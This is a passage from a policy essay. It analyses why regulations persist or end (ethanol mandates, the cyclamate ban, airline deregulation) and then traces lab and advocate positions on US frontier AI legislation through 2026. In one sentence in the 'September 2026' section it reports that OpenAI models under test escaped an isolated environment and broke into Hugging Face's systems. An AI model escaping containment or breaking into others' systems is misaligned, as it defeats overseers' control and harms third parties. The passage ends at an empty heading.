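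Each side had reasons to favor its own conclusion. The Renewable Fuels Association complained in its *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) that the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, had funded the study. The association represents ethanol producers, and the Department of Agriculture exists partly to help farmers.

If the department is right and the loss of soil carbon was only a tenth of what Lark and colleagues estimated, their figure of 38.7 grams would fall to about 12, most of it from fertiliser. Using that figure, the EPA's calculation puts ethanol's emissions about 4 per cent below petrol's, which fails the 20 per cent test, while Argonne's puts them about 32 per cent below, which passes. The climate case for corn ethanol is therefore much weaker than the EPA's 2010 projection suggested, but nobody has refuted it.

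### Why the tax credit ended and the mandate didn't

By 2010 Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups were asking Congress to let the ethanol tax credit expire. Some still supported the parts of the mandate for fuels made from grasses and waste. Al Gore, who as vice-president had cast a tie-breaking Senate vote for an ethanol rule in 1994, said in November 2010 that backing corn ethanol had been a mistake. He admitted that he had been thinking of the farmers of Iowa, an important state for presidential candidates.

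Congress renewed the credit for another year anyway. In June 2011 the Senate voted 73 to 27 to end it immediately, but that bill never became law. The credit expired on 31 December 2011 because Congress didn't extend it again.

By then the credit was worth 45 cents a gallon and cost the Treasury about $6 billion a year, while both parties were arguing about the deficit. It had also lost much of its value to ethanol producers. If the law already makes fuel companies buy 13 billion gallons, the credit doesn't make them buy more. If they want more than the law requires because oil is expensive, as it was in 2011, producers can sell their ethanol without the credit. The producers' trade groups put up little resistance. Like Indiana's liquor stores, they could give up the less valuable privilege and keep the more valuable one, which for them was the purchase requirement.

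The mandate has no expiry date, and its costs fall on fuel companies and drivers, so repealing it would do little to reduce the deficit. It has survived partly through inertia, but also because its supporters have defended it for years against oil refiners, who are rich and well organised. In November 2013 the EPA proposed a large cut in the required volumes for 2014, mainly because most petrol could take no more than 10 per cent ethanol. Corn growers and ethanol producers protested, and the final rule, completed two years later, set higher volumes than the EPA had proposed.

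The law allows the EPA to lower the volumes if the programme causes severe environmental harm, but by 2022 the agency had never changed them because of environmental performance, according to Lark and colleagues. Congress set volumes only up to 2022 and left later years to the agency. The EPA kept the part that corn ethanol can fill at about 15 billion gallons a year through 2025, and in June 2025 proposed the same amount for 2026 and 2027.

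Subsidies have returned too. A 2022 law created a tax credit for low-emission fuels, which ethanol producers can claim if their emissions are low enough. In July 2025 Congress extended the credit to 2029 and ordered officials to leave out emissions from indirect land-use change when scoring fuels from 2026 onwards. These emissions, which the scientists had been arguing about, come from land that farmers plough because ethanol has raised crop prices. Whichever scientists are right, leaving out these emissions makes the credit easier to earn.

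Environmental groups largely gave up on corn ethanol, but growers and producers kept defending it, and the mandate survived. Supporters still had a public argument after the climate case weakened, because they could say that ethanol reduced oil imports and helped rural towns. Lark and colleagues note that cutting the required volumes might change little now, because the plants and the market for their ethanol already exist.

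### Cyclamate

American companies widely used the artificial sweetener cyclamate in diet drinks in the 1960s, usually mixed with saccharin. It was much cheaper than sugar for the same sweetness. Gary Taubes and Cristin Kearns Couzens reported in *Mother Jones* in 2012 that the sugar industry spent more than $600,000 between 1963 and 1969 on research meant to show that cyclamate was harmful. An executive of the industry's research foundation explained the motive to a newspaper in 1969, saying that a business undersold that badly had better find something to throw at its competitor.

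The public case against cyclamate came from a 1958 law and from animal experiments. The law, known as the Delaney clause, forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. In October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), appeared on television with chicks that had grown deformed after she injected their eggs with cyclamate. Later that month, researchers reported bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts of the cyclamate and saccharin mixture. Within days the government announced that cyclamate would have to be removed from general foods, and the FDA completed the ban in 1970.

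Abbott Laboratories, the main maker of cyclamate, had commissioned the rat study itself. The sugar industry had tried to get rid of the sweetener, and its research may have made officials more suspicious. But once Abbott's results were known, the Delaney clause left the government little choice, so the ban would probably have happened without the sugar industry's money.

The evidence against cyclamate then weakened. The rats had eaten a mixture, so the tumours might have come from the saccharin, and most later studies of cyclamate alone did not reproduce them. In 1984 the FDA's cancer committee concluded that cyclamate did not cause cancer. The National Academy of Sciences agreed in 1985 that the evidence didn't show that cyclamate caused cancer by itself, but thought it might help other substances do so and recommended more research. The European Union now allows cyclamate in some foods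 and drinks, within limits.

Abbott had asked the FDA in 1973 to lift the ban. The agency refused in 1980. The law requires a company to prove that its additive is safe, and the commissioner decided that Abbott had not ruled out cancer or inherited genetic damage. Abbott and a trade group for low-calorie foods filed a second petition in 1982. The FDA never approved it, and it remains on file but nobody is reviewing it. Federal regulations still prohibit cyclamate in food.

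Abbott, a large company, spent money for more than a decade trying to get the cyclamate ban lifted. The burden of proof explains its failure better than opposition from the sugar industry does. The documents that Taubes and Couzens describe show that sugar producers campaigned for the ban, but they aren't evidence that those producers blocked Abbott's petitions afterwards.

From the mid-1980s, few companies had much to gain from another attempt to lift the ban on cyclamate. The original patent had expired long before, so a firm that paid for new safety studies would have had to share the market with any competitor that made cyclamate. Drinks companies could also use aspartame, which the FDA approved for soft drinks in 1983. Sugar producers and the makers of other sweeteners still benefit from the ban, but they don't have to defend it while nobody is challenging it.

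In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin under the same clause, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. The sugar industry would have gained from that ban too. But saccharin was by then the only low-calorie sweetener widely sold in the United States, and dieters, diabetics and drinks companies were furious. Congress blocked the ban before the end of the year. Losing cyclamate in 1969 had mattered less to these users because they could switch to saccharin. Demand for the sweetener seems to have mattered more than its competitors' interest in a ban.

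### Air fares

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what price. Its defenders said open competition would bankrupt airlines and leave small towns without flights. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and approved none.

The board had no power over flights within a single state, so fares on those flights showed what airlines would charge without it. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy heard that the flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while the one from Boston to Washington, only about 60 miles longer, cost about $42. According to McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation*, airlines that flew within one state charged less than the regulated ones and made more money.

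The regulated airlines were earning less than the average manufacturer. Recession and higher fuel prices were partly to blame, but so were the rules. The board controlled fares but not the number of flights or the quality of meals, so airlines competed on those. If the approved fare is $60 and a seat costs $50 to provide, each airline can win passengers from the others by flying more often. When they all do this, their planes fly emptier and the cost per passenger rises. Once it reaches $60, the $10 rent is gone, but travellers still pay the high fare.

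The board tried to control this sort of competition as well. It organised agreements between airlines to cut flights and wrote rules on the size of a coach seat and the amount of meat in a sandwich. A former chairman recalled in an article for the Cato Institute that the board had spent time on whether the staff of two affiliated airlines could wear similar uniforms.

Congress abolished most of this system in October 1978 with the Airline Deregulation Act, which ended the control of fares and entry and provided for the board's closure (Borenstein and Rose, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, 2014).

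### What interest-group theory explains about the airlines

Stigler and Peltzman's theory of regulation had seemed to fit the airlines well, so it was embarrassing when Congress deregulated them. *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) argued that regulation can use up the rent it creates. As their gains shrink, firms have less reason to pay to defend the rule, and politicians lose less support by dropping it.

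This explains why the industry was a weaker opponent than its size suggested. It also helps explain the position of United, the largest domestic airline, which was losing patience with a board that kept refusing to let it enter new markets or leave old ones. Kahn, who chaired the board in 1977 and 1978, wrote in *Deregulation* that the change owed a great deal to United's unhappiness. FEE reports that United announced in September 1976 that it did not fear deregulation, and that Airwest and Continental had joined it by the following June.

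However, most of the other airlines opposed deregulation, and so did the unions. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, whose 1985 book McDonnell discusses, saw this as a serious problem for any interest-group explanation, because the best-organised interests had lost. One reply is that some of the rent remained as higher wages, which the unions would defend. Another is that an airline earning little under regulation might still expect to earn less without it. Both may be true and would explain the opposition, but neither explains why it failed.

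The theory also has trouble explaining why regulation loosened rather than tightened. Airlines that had lost their rents could have asked for stricter limits on flights to restore those rents, and the board was already helping them limit flights. Trucking, which Congress largely deregulated in 1980, is even harder to explain, because operating licences were still valuable and the trucking companies and their union fought to keep the old system.

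Evidence and politics partly explain the repeal. The California fares gave politicians a simple story when voters were angry about inflation, and consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader supported repeal. Kahn's board began approving discount fares and new routes before Congress acted, so the airlines could no longer count on the protection they were defending. Levine, in *Revisionism Revised?*, concluded that the episode supported a modified form of the old view that governments regulate in the public interest, and that bad regulation might sometimes be a mistake. McDonnell credits both the economists' ideas and the interest groups. His view fits the evidence best, since the loss of rents made the airlines easier to defeat but repeal still needed people to push for it.

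Deregulation then gained defenders of its own. Kahn had said he wanted to scramble the airline eggs so thoroughly that nobody could unscramble them. By 1990, he could point to companies that had entered newly opened markets and would fight to stay there, and to older ones that had got used to setting their own prices. In 1978, Congress also created a ten-year subsidy to keep flights to small towns going, which it kept renewing and later made permanent.

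### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these cases with the earlier ones. The cases were chosen because each shows how a rule lasts or ends, so the share that survived is not a reliable estimate of how often rules outlive their reasons. They also underrepresent rules that agencies quietly dropped, because people rarely write case studies of those.

The ethanol mandate is the clearest example here of firms keeping a rule in place after many of its moral advocates stopped supporting it. The cyclamate ban has also lasted, but the firms that benefit from it have had to do little to keep it.

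| Rule | Did the reason weaken? | Did the moral advocates leave? | Did the firms stay? | What happened to the rule? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Prohibition | Partly | Mostly no | Few lawful firms had backed it | Repealed in 1933 | The government needed revenue and had a new majority |
| Indiana's Sunday sales ban | The religious reason did; the health reason was in dispute | They lost influence | No, liquor stores changed sides | Repealed in 2018 | Stores gave it up to protect their cold-beer monopoly |
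| Minnesota's Sunday sales ban | As in Indiana | They lost influence | Yes | Repealed in 2017 | An election changed the legislature |
| Texas's Sunday liquor ban | As in Indiana | Some churches still approve | Unclear | Still in force | Inertia or a coalition |
| Compulsory scrubbers | No, but cheaper ways to cut pollution existed | Partly | Yes, eastern coal producers | Congress dropped the percentage requirement in 1990; EPA rules kept it longer | A cap on emissions offered a cheaper route to the same goal |
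| Limits on CFCs | No, it grew stronger | No | Yes, DuPont came to support them | Governments tightened them | The danger was real |
| Ethanol tax credit | Yes, though still in dispute | Yes | Only weakly | Lapsed at the end of 2011 | It had an expiry date, and producers still had the mandate |
| Ethanol blending mandate | Yes, though still in dispute | Many did | Yes | Still in force | Growers and producers defend it, and it has no expiry date |
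| Cyclamate ban | Yes, though some doubts remain | Mostly moved on to other additives | They still gain but have little to defend against | Still in force | The burden of proof, then the lack of a determined petitioner |
| Control of air fares and routes | Yes | Yes, consumer advocates backed repeal | Most did, but United and some others left | Abolished from 1978 | Rents had shrunk, and reformers had good evidence |

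## Who has backed and opposed rules for frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI have often asked for regulation in speeches and essays, but some have also lobbied and spent money to stop particular bills. A company can easily favour regulation in general, but a bill contains clauses that it would have to obey. The companies' responses to bills are therefore more useful evidence of whether they form a coalition with AI-risk advocates, the people and groups who seek restrictions because they fear catastrophic harm from AI.

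### Two statements from 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could take a licence away. He wanted lighter rules for small companies. Licensing would give the state control over entry to the industry, which is one of the four things Stigler thought an industry wants from the state.

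Three weeks later, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's terms to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to get their way. He also counted people paid to warn about AI as bootleggers, which stretches the term because their pay doesn't come from limiting competition.

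OpenAI's later conduct fits this account poorly. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval to release a model would be disastrous. A company that expected to profit from licences would have little reason to argue against them. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have found licences easier to support when Congress was unlikely to create any.

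### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, gave the companies specific rules to accept or reject. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

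AI-risk advocates backed the bill from the start. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules, not a state. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their trained parameters are public.

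Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to put more emphasis on safety, took a middle position. In July it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them but left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

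The bill would mostly have burdened the labs that opposed it, because hardly any small competitor trained models that cost $100 million. Yandle's theory predicts that firms will fight a rule like that, so the labs' opposition doesn't prove that they aren't bootleggers. It is also little evidence of how they would respond to a rule that burdened their competitors more.

### State laws that passed

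Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. It required large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines for violations. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with European or federal standards instead, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

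During that fight, OpenAI tried to find out whether a bootlegger was behind its critics. It subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which was co-sponsoring SB 53. Encode had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the group. Calvin replied that Musk was not funding Encode, and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of the bill.

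New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker version, which takes effect in January 2027. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill.

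Illinois has gone further with a law that will soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* that Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, SB 315, after backing the laws in California and New York.

Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, championed SB 813, which proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. An early version gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries. That clause was the most likely to attract bootleggers, because it would have given developers a reason to want certification even if certification did nothing for safety. AB 1405 proposed a state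 register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

### Congress and preemption

Advocates and much of the industry have disagreed more sharply over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, than over any safety requirement. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to support it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* quotes Amodei's objection that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case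 for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Later proposals offered safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits twice a year, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, objected to the preemption.

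The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would make frontier developers publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The government would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill, but wanted officials to have more ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI's lobbyists later supported a bipartisan House proposal to require outside safety evaluators.

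The FRONTIER Act would also bar new state obligations on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has his own AI safety bill, objects to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Anthropic also published its own framework in June. The company now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a federal agency that could block models posing unacceptable risks. Amodei wrote that disclosure alone was no longer enough. The framework's duties would apply to developers that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

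### September 2026

OpenAI was slower to accept government rules. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman then said that AI development might have to slow down. According to Inc. Russia, he added that it would be hard to do this without letting the largest developers shut out competitors or appearing to collude. At that point OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them, but on 9 September it called for mandatory national rules.

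Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. He also wanted industry and democratic governments to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Altman and Musk agreed with him. Altman also backed a federal framework, but said companies shouldn't wait for new laws or exemptions before improving their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

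President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The New Republic quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Trump seems to have assumed that the rules would ruin the labs, but Yandle argued that firms that call for regulation expect to gain at their competitors' expense.

Some AI-risk advocates wanted much more than Amodei did. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, applies the ban to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

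A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were among the employees of leading labs who endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But OpenAI's Sam Altman said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

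### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could have stopped a model on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that labs could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the pay didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

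Many AI-risk advocates were furious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, criticized the draft and collected others' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin, the lawyer OpenAI had subpoenaed, thought the bill would protect people less than existing law does, because it would stop states from suspending dangerous models and make it very hard for the federal government to do so. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint about the courts. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, which had opposed preemption without a strong federal law.

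Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He was surprised that it didn't require the government to license auditors, since auditors competing for the labs' business might offer the cheapest and least bothersome inspection. He also saw a respectable reason to limit the government's power to shut models down, because a president could abuse that power against a company he disliked.

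Anthropic had grounds for that fear. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, and in June had used export controls to make it suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks. Some of Anthropic's critics accept that the danger of abuse is real, but object that the company responded by weakening a power that might be needed to stop a catastrophe.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that the draft's damage threshold came from California law. He promised to narrow the preemption and said the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that nobody used the power. thezvi reproduced his reply and was still dissatisfied.

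### The November proposals

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats, who had mostly resisted preemption, control of both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not preempt state laws that are more protective.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed five principles for a law covering only frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News summarise:

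- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work.
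- Regulators could stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

He also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed about state law and lawsuits, but he doubted that the audits would have much force and said the labs had not given evaluators all the access they had promised.

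OpenAI published its own essay the same day, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each successive level of capability. OpenAI suggested basing those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

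The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would stop cautious labs from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September and that this hurt it competitively. Like DuPont with CFCs, OpenAI has a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same rule, even if its fears are sincere.

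### The record by proposal

The table lists the main supporters and opponents, and the position of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Date | Proposal | What it would do | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman's licensing plan | License the most capable models | OpenAI, which later argued against prior approval | Andreessen | Congress did not adopt it |
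| February–September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Require safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown | AI-risk advocates, Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed |
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Stop state regulation | Lobbyists for large technology companies | Anthropic, state attorneys general from both parties | Senate removed it |
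| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Require disclosure and incident reports | Encode, Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI sought changes | Law |
| June–December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Require safety plans and incident reports | AI-risk advocates; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz | Law, after legislators agreed to weaken it |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Require independent auditors | Anthropic | Not established | Law |
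| 2025–2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designate verifiers; register auditors | Fathom, for SB 813 | Not established | State will soon designate and oversee verifiers |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Require audits; suspend state development laws for three years | Software trade groups | Public Citizen, AFL-CIO, some House Democrats | Split into separate bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Require disclosure and licensed auditors; limit state rules | Fathom | Critics of its preemption | In committee; Trahan is rewriting the preemption |
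| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development | Some lab employees | Altman and Amodei reject a halt | Not passed |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Require evaluation; let a court block models in an emergency | Anthropic; Bullock in part | Many AI-risk advocates | Anthropic promised changes |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's five principles | Require testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period | Anthropic; Mowshowitz in part | Critics who allege capture | No bill text yet |
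| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's limits on capability | Tie progress to proven safeguards | OpenAI | Not established | No bill text yet |

### The charges of capture

In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He had raised the same suspicion as a senator in 2024. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

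Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has since said that its proposals restrain the largest companies and so help smaller ones. These points answer the charge about start-ups but not the charge that the labs want to limit competition among themselves.

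Amodei's call for coordination in September 2026 made that second charge more serious. Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* invoked bootleggers and Baptists by name and argued that slowing down together would let the labs cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken.

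The cartel charge has some merit. Competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products are limiting competition, whatever their reason, and American antitrust law would normally forbid it. Amodei acknowledged the problem by asking for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, with the government mediating them. He also wrote that regulation covering every American frontier company would work better than voluntary agreement. *The New Republic* accepts Gomez's description of the coordination plan, but concludes that public regulators should set the standards after consulting groups besides the companies.

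The capture charge is further from proof. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that the industry changed policy. Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals, so at the federal level the accusers can so far show only an attempt at capture. They also rarely explain what rules would serve the public if AI is as dangerous as the advocates believe. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects mainly that Anthropic has ties to the organisations likely to do the evaluating. That objection concerns who would carry out the rules, not whether they are needed.

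Gomez's position shows that people who make the charge may agree in large part with the people they accuse. After denouncing Amodei's plan, he, like Amodei, proposed independent testing modeled on bank regulators. They differed mainly over who would define the risks, which Gomez didn't want left to a few companies.

### Money in elections

Both sides have paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it wasn't funding the group. About a year after backing the group, he co-wrote OpenAI's essay on limiting superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he wants national standards instead of state laws.

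Meta put $65 million into its own committees and later withdrew $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The two sides spent against each other in New York, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future chose him as its first target because of the RAISE Act, and a committee in the Public First network spent $450,000 supporting him. That support is close to what Smith and Yandle call the cooperative form of coalition, in which firms fund the campaigners. But Bores attacked Anthropic's draft bill a few months later, so if the company had hoped to buy his agreement, it failed.

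### Moral arguments against regulation

The investors and companies that oppose frontier AI rules also combine a moral argument with a commercial interest. Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and compared deaths that AI might have prevented to murder. Others argue that regulation would let China take the lead in AI or leave a few companies in control of it. These arguments are serious, but they also suit a firm that owns shares in AI start-ups, just as warnings about careless competitors suit Anthropic.

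The trade association CCIA, which represents large technology companies, opposes a patchwork of state laws and says it would hurt small businesses most. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

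In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, told Congress that a large company like his had the resources to follow more rules and that a small one might find it harder. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* recalls the remark as a warning about Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta has since fought several frontier AI rules, however. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI in the summer of 2026, Altman and Musk praised the idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Meta could have complied more easily than a start-up, but some proposals would have made it riskier to publish the open-weight models it was releasing, so no one could have predicted its position from its size alone.

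Anyone who checks Anthropic's interest in a rule for signs of capture should also check Andreessen Horowitz's interest in stopping it.

### How well the theory fits

In September 2026 Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates supported (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the labs also profit from these measures, the two groups form a coalition by Yandle's definition. The agreement doesn't extend to a ban on superintelligence, and advocates and labs have also disagreed about preemption and about how easily the government should be able to block a model.

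Among the state bills, most leading labs fought SB 1047, which was vetoed, while Anthropic backed or welcomed three that became law. This fits Yandle's claim that rules need support from both moral advocates and firms, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act were also much milder than SB 1047. A governor reluctant to burden an important industry might have signed them without Anthropic's help. A fairer test would compare bills of similar strength with and without a lab's support, but there are too few such bills so far.

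Yandle also suggested that Baptists may leave the details to whoever stands to gain. AI-risk advocates have not done that. Within days, they were arguing about the damage thresholds, court procedure and licensing of auditors in Anthropic's draft. Amodei then moved towards their position on several of these points in his November principles. He now wanted licensed evaluators, freedom for states to go further, and regulators who could act before a catastrophe was imminent.

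The advocates' anger may have caused the change, but the election could also explain it. A Democratic House was unlikely to accept the draft's preemption, and Trahan had moved to protect stronger state laws 11 days before Amodei's essay. An essay commits a company to less than a bill does, so the next draft Anthropic gives legislators will be better evidence of what it wants.

Erickson had noted in the column that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability. Erickson argued that audits cost about the same whatever a company's size, while liability grows with what a product does and would hurt Anthropic. In November Amodei said that existing liability should stay. That counts slightly against Erickson's suspicion, but Amodei was only declining to ask for protection that Anthropic hadn't sought in its draft either.

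The draft remains the clearest case in this record of a lab appearing to put its own interests ahead of the advocates' aims. But the clauses that angered the advocates most would have protected Anthropic from the government, not from its competitors. A bootlegger wants a strict rule that binds others, but Anthropic was asking for limits on how strictly the government could treat frontier developers, including Anthropic itself.

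## What frontier AI rules would be worth to the leading labs

Anthropic is the easiest of the leading labs to make estimates for, because it published its finances before listing its shares in November 2026. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, put its revenue for the first half of that year at about $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion at an annual rate. Revenue for the whole year is probably higher, because the company was growing fast. Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the six months is a poor guide to whether it makes money from selling AI, because most of the loss came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares.

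### Paying for embedded evaluators

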